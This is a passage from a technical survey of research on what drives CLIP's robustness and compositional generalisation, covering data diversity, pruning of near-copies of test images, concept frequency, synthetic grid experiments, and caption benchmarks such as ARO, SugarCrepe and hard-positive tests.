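Even a dataset with matched images keeps whatever regularities its photographs have. If most of the dogs stand on grass, rewriting the captions won't change that. Researchers who generate their own data can control which things appear together. They could render the same dog in the same pose and setting, once as a photograph and once as a sketch, and give the two versions captions that differ only in the word for the style.

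Nguyen and colleagues list three ways of producing such data: rendering virtual scenes, generating images from text, and generating captions for existing images. All three offer finer control than web data, but the generators can introduce confounders. For example, an image generator used to make photographs of dogs may have learned what dogs look like partly from sketches. A model trained on those photographs would then benefit indirectly from sketches, even if the experiment was meant to exclude them. Rendering avoids this because the programmer specifies the shapes and lighting, but rendered images may share textures or edges that real ones lack.

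The most controlled dataset of all is one that exists only as a formula, and Nguyen and colleagues use one to explain their mixing result. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and its input is $x = y\theta$ plus random noise. The vector $\theta$ is the direction that separates the two classes. Two test sets have their own directions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and signal-to-noise levels, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. For a simple linear classifier with many dimensions and examples, accuracy on test set $i$ approaches

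$$\mathrm{acc}_i = \Phi\big(c\,\rho_i\cos(\theta_i,\theta)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ collects everything that depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training method. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to both accuracies and dividing makes $c$ cancel:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)} = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}.$$

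More data therefore moves a model along a line whose slope depends on the direction of the training data. This reproduces the regularity that effective robustness relies on.

Suppose now that a fraction $w$ of the data comes from a source with direction $a$ and the rest from a source with direction $b$. The classifier learns the average direction $\bar\theta = wa + (1-w)b$. Writing the cosines as dot products, the slope for the mixture is

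$$S(\bar\theta) = \lambda S(a) + (1-\lambda)S(b), \qquad \lambda = \frac{w\,\theta_1\!\cdot a}{\theta_1\!\cdot\bar\theta}.$$

If each source alone gives better-than-chance accuracy on the first test, $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture's slope must then lie between the slopes of its sources, as it did for YFCC and LAION.

The formula fixes everything else, so the dilution here must happen because the classifier can learn only one direction and mixing sources averages their directions. It is much less clear whether this is also the reason in CLIP, because a large network can learn many features and use different ones for different images. It could in principle learn the shape of a dog from photographs and the look of a sketch from drawings of other animals, then use both on a sketch of a dog, which a classifier that only averages its sources cannot do.

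## Diversity of images: new combinations or familiar examples

A varied training set could help CLIP combine features in new ways, but it is also more likely to contain images like the test images. Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution, which fits both explanations. Telling them apart requires a more precise definition of "diverse."

### Four kinds of diversity, and overlap with the test

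Imagine a training set as a grid, with a row for each class and a column for each domain, such as photographs, sketches or paintings. The cell for dogs and sketches holds all the sketches of dogs, and in most datasets many cells are empty. People may call a dataset more diverse because it has:

- more domains (paintings join the photographs and sketches, which adds a column)
- more classes within a domain (sketches of horses join the sketches of cats)
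- more combinations of class and domain (more cells anywhere in the grid have images)
- more examples per combination (the photographs of dogs now include more breeds, poses and backgrounds)

In a dataset of fixed size, including more combinations leaves fewer examples of each. If $C$ cells have images and each has $m$ of them, the total is $N = C \times m$, so filling twice as many cells halves the number of images in each.

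The diversity of the training images is separate from their overlap with the test set. A test on dog sketches uses images from one cell of the grid, and the training data may have none in that cell, however diverse the rest is. If it does include dog sketches, some may be copies of test images and others quite different drawings. Sketches of cats and cars belong to other cells but share the same domain, and a model may learn from them how line drawings represent objects. Whether they count as overlap depends on the ability being tested. A test of domain generalisation excludes all sketches from training because the whole domain must be new, while a test of compositional generalisation excludes only dog sketches because only the combination must be new.

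### Removing near-copies of the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on unfamiliar styles because it was trained on almost the same pictures. They used LAION-200M, the 199 million image-text pairs left after they removed duplicates and very similar images from LAION-400M.

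About 3.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in the LAION-400M training data, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. Looser resemblance was measured by the cosine similarity between two images' vectors in an existing CLIP model. The tested model correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This doesn't show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because conventional drawings may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

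They therefore deleted the similar images and retrained the model. Write $s(x,t)$ for the similarity between a LAION image $x$ and a test image $t$. They removed $x$ if, for any test image,

$$s(x,t) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(z,t).$$

They removed every LAION image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did. They also added ImageNet's training photographs to both the original and the pruned LAION data. The pruned data therefore contained no closer match to any test sketch than ImageNet's training set did.

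The rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A separate pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. These drops are probably larger than chance variation. As a rough gauge of that variation, accuracy on ObjectNet moved by 1.1 points when the researchers removed only 377,340 images, chosen for their similarity to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

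However, these drops are small compared with CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet. A model of that kind with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% on sketches, going by the usual relation between the two tests. CLIP was still about 31 points ahead when trained without the images most similar to the test images, so near-copies explain only a small part of its advantage.

The experiment left some familiar examples in the training data. A dog sketch stayed if it resembled the test sketches less than their closest ImageNet pictures did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that most sketches of other objects stayed too. They left open whether CLIP could learn to recognize sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

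### Removing every sketch, painting and drawing

Several of the same researchers then removed the unfamiliar styles altogether. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) divided images into natural ones, which keep fine textures, and renditions such as sketches, paintings and clipart, which have flat or simplified textures. They labelled collages, images that were mainly text and other unclear cases as ambiguous.

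They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 12,000 from the test sets by hand, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set strict thresholds, so that in a validation set 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained a noticeable share of images from the wrong domain.

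They trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions, after cleaning.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
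| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on the random sample. The ratio of their accuracies was around 0.4 on most of the rendition test sets, and it stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. On natural images, the model trained without renditions did at least as well as the one trained on the random sample.

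The random sample isn't an ideal comparison, because it also contains many ambiguous images that the natural set lacks. With the strict thresholds, ambiguous images make up 64% of LAION-200M. The two replacement sets avoid this problem, since they contain only images that the classifiers clearly recognised as natural or as renditions. Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions lowered the score on natural images by about 1 point and raised the score on renditions by 24 points. This is strong evidence that CLIP needs renditions in training to do well on renditions.

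The random sample probably had only 4.5 to 8 million renditions, yet it gave nearly the same accuracy as 13 million did. Either the benefit of more renditions levels off quickly or the ambiguous images help too. The 17.8% may also be slightly too high for a model that has never seen a rendition, because 98% precision could leave about a million misplaced images in the natural set.

This result is compatible with the 2023 one because the earlier pruning left most renditions in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the version of LAION that the 2023 experiment had pruned for all six test sets at once. At least 6.4% of its 187 million images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. So CLIP needed renditions in its training data, but they didn't have to include most near-copies of the test images. The 2024 result challenges the earlier interpretation,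 that scale and diversity had taught CLIP more general features, but both sets of measurements can be right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the 2024 result more broadly, as a direct challenge to the earlier one.

Neither experiment settles whether CLIP combines what it learns. Removing all renditions removes the dog sketches, but also every other image from which the model could have learned how sketches depict things. Another result suggests that some combining happens. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to sets of natural images, models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. These models evidently learned something from photographs that they could use on drawings.

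### Counting examples of each concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted images rather than removing them. They collected 4,029 concepts, mainly class names and nouns, from 27 test datasets and estimated how often each occurred in five training datasets. An image–text pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

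For the CLIP models, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} f.$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore goes with the same gain of $\beta$ points. If going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples adds 10 points, the next 10 points require another 900,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that these models learn concepts very inefficiently, and that people should not call their performance zero-shot when the training data contains the tested concepts.

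The pattern held across architectures, training datasets and tasks, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but it is still a correlation. Dogs are more frequent than rare birds, and they probably also appear in more styles, have more consistent names in captions and fill more of the picture. In the grid, a frequent concept tends to have more filled cells in its row as well as more images per cell. The tagger may also be worse at recognising rare concepts, which would make their counts less accurate. Any of these differences could produce some of the correlation.

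Udandarao and colleagues controlled for one of these differences. They removed the 50 million images in LAION-200M that were most similar to the test images, retrained CLIP on the remaining 150 million, and found that frequency still predicted accuracy. Close resemblance therefore can't be the whole explanation. But they didn't choose which concepts would be frequent, so the other differences between frequent and rare concepts remained.

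Retraining with different numbers of examples of the same classes gives stronger evidence about the effect of frequency. Kempf and colleagues did this on a small scale, adding between 5% and 100% of the available images of 15 classes in a given style while keeping the total size of the dataset fixed. In four of the five styles they tested, accuracy on these classes rose roughly in proportion to the number of images added, without the logarithmic levelling-off. The range of image counts was much narrower than in Udandarao and colleagues' comparison, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the difference suggests that a curve fitted across many concepts is a poor way to predict how adding examples of one concept would change accuracy.

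### Choosing which cells to fill

Kempf and colleagues' main experiment directly tests whether CLIP can handle new combinations. They used DomainNet, a collection of labelled images in 345 classes and six domains: photographs, clipart, infographs, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (simple doodles). They set aside 15 classes for testing, including lions, penguins, bananas and saxophones, each from a different broad category. When sketches were the test domain, they always tested the model on sketches of these 15 classes. The model had to choose among all 345 class names, so guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

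They built four training sets:

- **Natural only:** photographs of all the classes, from ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet.
- **Other domains:** the photographs plus clipart, infographs, paintings and quickdraw images of all 345 classes, but no sketches.
- **Some sketches:** the photographs plus sketches of the 330 classes not used for testing.
- **Other domains and some sketches:** all of the above.

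To see how well a model could do with familiar examples, they also trained versions on sketches of the 15 tested classes. DomainNet has no captions, so they generated captions from templates. Half of the templates named the style, and the other half used a general word such as "image".

To keep the sets similar in size, they took random subsets that preserved the balance of classes and of added domains as far as possible. The natural-only set was still slightly smaller than the others.

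They repeated the procedure with each of the other non-photographic domains as the test domain. The table shows percent accuracy for three of these domains, with the spread over three seeds.

| Training set | Sketches | Clipart | Paintings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural only | 19.5 ± 0.7 | 20.3 ± 0.7 | 34.1 ± 1.4 |
| Other domains | 30.1 ± 1.4 | 27.4 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 0.5 |
| Some classes of the test domain | 19.2 ± 2.0 | 17.1 ± 1.2 | 31.4 ± 0.1 |
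| Other domains and some classes of the test domain | 28.1 ± 0.8 | 27.6 ± 1.5 | 34.6 ± 1.2 |
| The same, plus the tested classes | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 36.6 ± 1.0 | 41.8 ± 1.4 |

Training on other domains raised accuracy on sketches by about 10 points before the model had seen any sketches from DomainNet. Kempf and colleagues attribute this gain to the diversity of domains. However, when they added the domains one at a time, clipart and paintings helped most, while infographs and quickdraw images helped little or even slightly reduced accuracy. Sketches, in turn, were the most useful addition for recognising clipart. Clipart and sketches of a lion often share clear outlines and flat surfaces, so part of the gain may come from training images that look like the test images, even though they carry a different domain label.

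The results for paintings support this reading. Adding the other domains made no difference there, perhaps because paintings already look more like photographs than like clipart or doodles. Adding more domains doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since the added domains also have to resemble the test domain in some useful way.

### Why seeing some sketches can hurt

Sketches of 330 other classes did not improve accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested classes, which was 28.1% with the additional sketches and 30.1% without them. With three seeds, this difference is too small to be convincing, and the corresponding difference for clipart was close to zero. The lack of improvement is still surprising, because one would expect hundreds of classes in the right style to help clearly.

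This would happen if the model had learned the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues suspected, which is to assign every sketch to one of the classes it saw as sketches. It could easily learn this from the contrastive loss. During training, a sketch of a dog matches a caption about a dog, but no sketch ever matches a caption about a lion. Whenever a sketch and a lion caption appear in the same batch, the loss pushes their vectors apart.

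A simplified model shows how this leads to errors. Suppose the vector for a lion sketch is the sum of a part $a$ for the object and a part $b$ for the sketch style, and let $v_{\text{lion}}$ and $v_{\text{dog}}$ be the vectors for the two class names. CLIP wrongly answers "dog" if

$$b \cdot (v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{lion}}) > a \cdot (v_{\text{lion}} - v_{\text{dog}}).$$

The right side measures how much more the object looks like a lion than a dog. The left side measures how much more strongly the model associates the sketch style with dogs than with lions. Training on sketches of dogs but not lions increases the left side, so the model can mistake a sketched lion for a dog even when it represents the lion's shape well.

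If this explanation is right, sketches of classes that aren't among the 345 possible answers should teach the model about the style without favouring any wrong answer. To test this, Kempf and colleagues replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes with no counterpart in DomainNet. Accuracy on the tested classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other domains present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them.

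The replacement sketches also came from a different collection and covered up to 550 classes instead of 330, so they may simply have been more varied. A follow-up experiment makes greater variety less likely to be the whole explanation. Kempf and colleagues kept all the classes from ImageNet-Sketch, added the 330 DomainNet classes, and then removed the DomainNet classes in steps. If class variety were all that mattered, accuracy should have fallen as classes were removed, but it rose at all but two of the steps.

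Classifiers trained on labels showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on sketches was 27.4% when they were trained only on the other domains, 22.2% after adding sketches of the 330 classes, and 30.1% after instead adding sketches of classes outside the answer list. The shortcut therefore doesn't depend on captions or on the contrastive loss. Counting how often the models label a lion sketch as one of the 330 classes would test this more directly, without retraining.

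These results support a modest form of compositional generalisation. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 36.9% without any sketches of the tested classes in the added data, and adding such sketches to the original high-diversity mixture gave 44.3%. On these figures, the model could get about 70% of the possible improvement from new combinations. The share falls to about 56% when measured against the higher accuracy of 50.3%, which the model reached with photographs and sketches of every class but no other domains, probably because more sketches fit into a dataset of the same size.

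The score of 36.9% also depends on which classes CLIP can choose from. Someone using CLIP to label a collection of drawings would normally want to include classes that it saw as sketches during training, and the shortcut would then be a problem again.

Kempf and colleagues repeated their experiments with two larger base datasets, CC3M and CC12M, but tested only clipart and sketches. Adding images of the 330 classes to the natural-only set lowered accuracy in all six combinations of base dataset and test domain, with the largest drop on sketches with CC12M, from 48.3% to 41.7%. When the other domains were also present, the same addition raised accuracy in four cases and lowered it in two. Partial exposure therefore lowers accuracy fairly consistently when photographs make up nearly all the rest of the data, but not when other styles are included.

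Familiar examples are also hard to keep out of web data such as CC12M. The CC12M "natural-only" model scored higher on sketches than the model in the main experiment that had trained on sketches of the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues note that CC12M contains many sketches and clipart, so this model had not learned from photographs alone.

They also suggest that compositional generalisation could explain why CLIP did so well after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-copies from LAION in 2023. The pruned data still had sketches of many other objects, which may have been enough. This is plausible, but the pruned data may also have kept less similar sketches of the tested classes. To distinguish these explanations at that scale, researchers would have to remove all sketches of chosen classes and keep the other sketches. Kempf and colleagues propose basing a larger version of their experiment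 on LAION-Natural, but they lacked the computing power to run it.

### Filling a grid of shapes and colours

With artificial images, researchers know exactly which images show each combination of properties. In an early example, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which gives eight possible combinations. Four of these are enough to show each property changing on its own: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property.

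Okawa and colleagues found that the model first learned the combinations in its training data. It then learned to produce new combinations that differed from the nearest training combination in one property, and later ones that differed in two, such as small blue triangles. The same data could therefore look sufficient or insufficient depending on when the researchers stopped training. Combinations that involved rarer properties took considerably more training steps to learn.

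The ability to produce new combinations seemed to appear suddenly. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If all three probabilities are 0.6, the score is only 0.22, but if they are all 0.95, it is 0.86. Steady progress on each property can look like a sudden jump in the combined score. Part of the jump comes from this choice of measure, although a picture does need all three properties to be correct. Okawa and colleagues compare their experiments to studies of mice or fruit flies and warn against applying the findings directly to large models.

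Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used a larger grid to separate the number of combinations from the number of images. They trained image classifiers to recognise two properties at once, for example a digit and its colour. Each property has $n$ values, and each value appears in training with only $k$ values of the other. With $n=3$ and $k=2$, the training data contains six of the nine combinations, and the model is tested on the other three. In that setting, digit recognition fell by about 78% on new combinations, while recognition of some other properties hardly fell.

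More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and up to 120,000 for two of the datasets, but accuracy on new combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. They conclude that diversity matters more than scale. However, they ran this test with $k=1$, where each digit appears in only one colour. A model can then label every training image correctly from colour alone, and more such images can't show it whether to use colour or shape. This is an extreme case, and extra images might help more when each value appears in several combinations.

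More combinations did help. When the models had seen less than about 10% of the combinations, they did no better than chance on new ones. With 25% to 75%, they reached 60–80% accuracy, and with more than 75%, they exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Uselis and colleagues deliberately gave the models favourable conditions by choosing the best version of each model by its accuracy on the test itself.

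They also found that more combinations led to more orderly internal vectors. In the ideal case, the vector for a combination is simply the sum of one vector for each property. A model could then work out the vector for a dog sketch from three familiar combinations:

$$u_{\text{dog, sketch}} = u_{\text{dog, photo}} + u_{\text{cat, sketch}} - u_{\text{cat, photo}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if vectors have this form, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that recognises all the others. This applies only once the network already represents images in this way, and in their experiments the networks needed about three-quarters of the combinations to do so.

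The share of possible combinations that a model needs to see in training varies. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes CLIP-style models trained on artificial scenes with several objects, then tested on scenes containing only new objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them, or 200. With 2,500 or more, they needed about 30%, which is at least 750. With more possible combinations, the models needed to see a smaller share but a larger number. This matters for web data, where the number of possible combinations is enormous and most are probably rare or absent.

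Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare combinations and examples more directly in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models on artificial images, varying the share of possible combinations included and the number of images of each. This is the trade-off described by $N = C \times m$. Many combinations with few images each gave better results than few combinations with many images each.

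Sethi and colleagues also tested values outside the training range, which is a different problem from recombining familiar values. Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with reasonable reliability only up to about 4 pixels beyond the top of that range or 2 pixels below the bottom. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. A new domain may be closer to this problem than to a missing combination of familiar values, although styles don't lie on a simple numerical scale.

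It is still unclear how far large models have the orderly structure that helps on these grids. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models (2026)* argues theoretically that such structure is necessary for models that meet certain conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested for it in CLIP and in DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. They estimated a vector for each value of a property from two combinations, then used these vectors to classify the rest. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, with accuracy above 90% for some properties, but neither was close to perfect overall. Uselis and colleagues did not control what these models were trained on, so some of the "new" combinations may have been in the training data.

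## Captions, and whether a better score means an ability was learned

CLIP learns by matching images with captions, so what the captions say affects what it learns about the images. Researchers often use this to explain failures. For example, CLIP often can't tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", and it handles captions containing "no" or "not" badly. The usual argument has four steps:

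1. Ordinary captions give a model little reason to learn some ability, such as using word order.
2. Models trained on these captions fail a test of that ability.
3. Adding captions that require the ability raises the score.
4. The models have therefore learned the ability.

A well-controlled experiment can show that the added captions raised the score. But the captions may have done so by teaching the model a shortcut, in which case the better score doesn't show that the model learned the ability.

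### Why CLIP can ignore word order

The argument became prominent with *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022). A bag of words records which words a text contains, but not their order. To test whether models treat captions this way, the researchers built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark with over 50,000 cases. In one part, the model is given a photograph of, for example, a cat crouching near an open door. It must choose between the correct caption, "the crouched cat and the open door", and one with the adjectives swapped, "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP got 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a similar test of relations, such as the one between a horse and grass, it got 59%.

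In the other two parts, the model must tell the original caption from four rearranged versions of it. CLIP was right 46% of the time on MSCOCO captions and 59% on Flickr30k captions, compared with 20% for guessing. So CLIP does use word order, though much less than a person would, and is not literally a bag-of-words model.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why earlier tests had missed this. Most of those tests were retrieval tasks, in which a model has to match an image to its caption. The researchers shuffled all the words in every MSCOCO caption and repeated the task. BLIP, another image–text model, ranked a correct caption first for 81% of images with normal captions and 69% with shuffled ones. CLIP fell from 50% to 34%. The researchers call such losses marginal, which seems too weak a word for CLIP's loss of about a third of its correct answers. But both models could evidently get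 most of their correct answers without using word order.

CLIP's training task is also a form of retrieval, and its loss shows why word order may matter so little. Suppose the text encoder ignores order, so that a caption and its rearranged version get the same vector. If both are in the batch, the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ is at most

$$\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{ii}} + e^{s_{ii}}} = \frac{1}{2},$$

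and the loss for that choice is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Without the rearranged version in the batch, there is no such limit, and an encoder that ignores order can bring the loss close to zero. Web data rarely puts two captions with the same words and different meanings in one batch.

In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this. Under idealised conditions that include unlimited data, some text encoders meet CLIP's objective perfectly but can't tell a correct caption from one with swapped, replaced or added words. This shows that the objective allows such encoders, but not that training produces them.

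Changing the training captions has also produced some evidence. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, Tejankar and colleagues found in 2021 that training contrastive models on bags of words instead of full captions did little harm to zero-shot classification. This supports the first step of the argument, at least for classification. If a model trained without word order still classifies well, learning word order would do little to improve its classification.

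### Training on captions with swapped words

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to train CLIP to use word order by adding hard negatives to its training data. A hard negative is a wrong answer that differs only slightly from the right one. For each MSCOCO caption, they made a wrong one by swapping two nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other elements, and added it to the batch. They also added images that closely resembled those already in the batch. They called the resulting model NegCLIP.

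NegCLIP is OpenAI's CLIP trained further on MSCOCO with hard negatives, so any gain could have come from MSCOCO itself. The researchers therefore trained a control model on MSCOCO without the hard negatives. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, MSCOCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
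| Word order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |

The hard negatives raised the scores on word order by 41 to 50 points over the control, which is far too much to put down to chance. Training on ordinary captions made the model worse at picking the original word order, which fits the idea that such captions don't reward this ability. NegCLIP had both swapped captions and similar images, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

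The results for individual relations are less encouraging. This table gives accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Relation | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| wearing | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| on | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| in front of | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| under | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| to the left of | 49 | 50 | 50 |

NegCLIP is nearly perfect on "wearing", where one of the two captions is usually absurd, such as "the shirt is wearing the man". It does no better than guessing on "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both captions are usually sensible. These two relations make up nearly two-thirds of the test cases, but they barely affect the overall score of 81% because that score gives every relation equal weight.

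NegCLIP also got much worse than CLIP on "behind" but better on "in front of". People tend to mention the most noticeable object first, and that object is often in the foreground. A model that had learned to prefer captions that name the foreground object first, whatever the relation, would do well on "in front of" and badly on "behind". The control model shows a similar pattern, so the pattern probably comes partly from MSCOCO's ordinary captions. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the opposite changes better than a general improvement in understanding relations, which should have raised both scores.

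### What a model can score without the image

A model can reject an absurd caption without using the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often this works on existing benchmarks by running two text-only models on them. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar.

"The open cat and the crouched door" is an odd phrase whatever the picture shows, so a model can reject it as a caption without seeing the picture. On nine of ten existing tests, at least one of two text-only models, Vera and a grammar model, beat every CLIP model. Vera chose the right caption in 83% of the attribute cases in ARO, while the best of 17 CLIP models did so in 63%. On the MSCOCO word-order test, the grammar model scored 74% and the best CLIP model 45%.

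CLIP's low scores suggest that it mostly didn't use these cues. The cues are a problem for models trained on hard negatives, because their training captions came from the same kinds of automatic edits as the test captions. Such a model could learn to recognise the odd wording that these edits produce.

Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, to remove these cues. They asked ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were fluent and plausible, and people discarded any that still described the image. They then balanced the remaining cases. Let $M$ be the score that a text-only model gives to a caption, and define the gap

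$$g = M(\text{correct caption}) - M(\text{wrong caption}).$$

A positive gap means the text-only model would choose correctly. For every case with a given gap, the benchmark includes one with the opposite gap, balancing plausibility and grammar together. On the 7,512 remaining cases, both text-only models score about 50%. The crouched cat example would probably be excluded, but "a black cat and a white door" might be included, since the cat and the door could each be either colour.

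They then trained their own versions of NegCLIP and tested them on both kinds of benchmark. Compared with ordinary training on MSCOCO, training with swapped captions raised accuracy on the older kind of swap test from 69% to 94%, but on SugarCrepe's swap test only from 71% to 76%. Training on captions with one word replaced raised the score on the older kind of benchmark from 77% to 95%, but the SugarCrepe score only from 85% to 88%.

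Hard negatives closed much less of the gap between the model and people on SugarCrepe than on the older test, so less room for improvement isn't the main reason the SugarCrepe gains look small. On the swap tests, where people scored nearly 100% in both cases, hard negatives closed about 82% of the gap on the older test and about 19% on SugarCrepe. For replaced words, they closed nearly all of the gap on the older test and about a quarter on SugarCrepe.

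Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit the cues instead of improving at composition. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that most of the gain depended on the cues but some may have been real. ChatGPT's captions also differ in style from the automatically edited ones, so the models might have learned something useful that didn't carry over well to the new style. But SugarCrepe removes only two kinds of cue, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge, so even the remaining gain may depend on other cues.

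### Altered captions that are still true

SugarCrepe still has one correct caption and one wrong one for each image, and the wrong one is always an altered version of the correct one. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added a third caption that is altered but still correct, which they call a hard positive. For the photograph of the cat, the captions are:

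- **Original:** "the crouched cat and the open door"
- **Hard negative:** "the open cat and the crouched door"
- **Hard positive:** "the open door and the crouched cat"

For the same photograph, ARO only requires the model to score the original caption above the hard negative. SugarCrepe would require a hard negative that sounds as natural as the original. Kamath and colleagues require the model to score both the original and the hard positive above the hard negative. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, since two of the six possible rankings of the three captions put the hard negative last.

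In one of their examples, a model passes the test with two captions but fails the test with three. For a picture of brown grass, CLIP gave similarities of 0.236 to "brown grass", 0.240 to "blue grass" and 0.249 to "chestnut grass". A model trained on hard negatives gave 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. It correctly scored brown above blue, but also scored blue above chestnut.

This can happen because every altered caption in its training was wrong. The model can therefore reduce the loss just by detecting that a caption was altered, without determining whether the change made it false. Suppose the text encoder shifts the vector of any altered caption from $v$ to roughly $v + d$. The caption's similarity to an image with vector $u$ then changes by about $u \cdot d$. If $d$ points away from most image vectors, this lowers the similarity for most images, including ones that the altered caption describes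 correctly.

Kamath and colleagues tested CLIP and several models trained on hard negatives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with two captions and with three. Doveh and colleagues trained DAC-LLM on hard negatives and on extra captions from a language model.

| Model | Replaced word, two captions | Replaced word, three captions | Swap, two captions | Swap, three captions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
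| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives and positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |

DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP on replaced words when there are two captions, but only 2 points higher when there are three. Nearly all of its apparent advantage came from cases where it also rejected a true alternative.

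A lower score with three captions is unsurprising because the test is harder, so the direction of the errors is more informative. In 38.7% of the replaced-word cases, DAC-LLM ranked the original above the hard negative but ranked the hard positive below the hard negative. It made the opposite mistake, ranking the hard positive above the hard negative and the original below, in only 1.4%. For CLIP, the figures were about 15% and 8%. If DAC-LLM were merely inconsistent, it should make the two errors about equally often, so this is strong evidence that it had learned to reject altered wording.

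The evidence is much weaker for swaps, where DAC-LLM made the two errors in 10.9% and 10.7% of cases, and NegCLIP in 14.2% and 12.2%. This may be because the original captions in that test come from a template that joins two phrases with "and". "The open door and the crouched cat" looks no more altered than the original, so a model that rejects captions that look altered would not reject it on that basis. The models trained on hard negatives also kept most of their lead over CLIP on swaps when the third caption was added. They may have got better at linking adjectives to nouns, although most of the hard negatives in this test sound odd enough for a text-only model to reject.

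Kamath and colleagues then added hard positives to the training data. They took 591,753 MSCOCO captions, automatically edited each one to make a hard negative, and used the language model Llama 2 to write a hard positive for each. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, adding hard positives raised accuracy with three captions from 55.7% to 58.0% for replaced words and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swaps. People scored 97% for replaced words and 100% for swaps.

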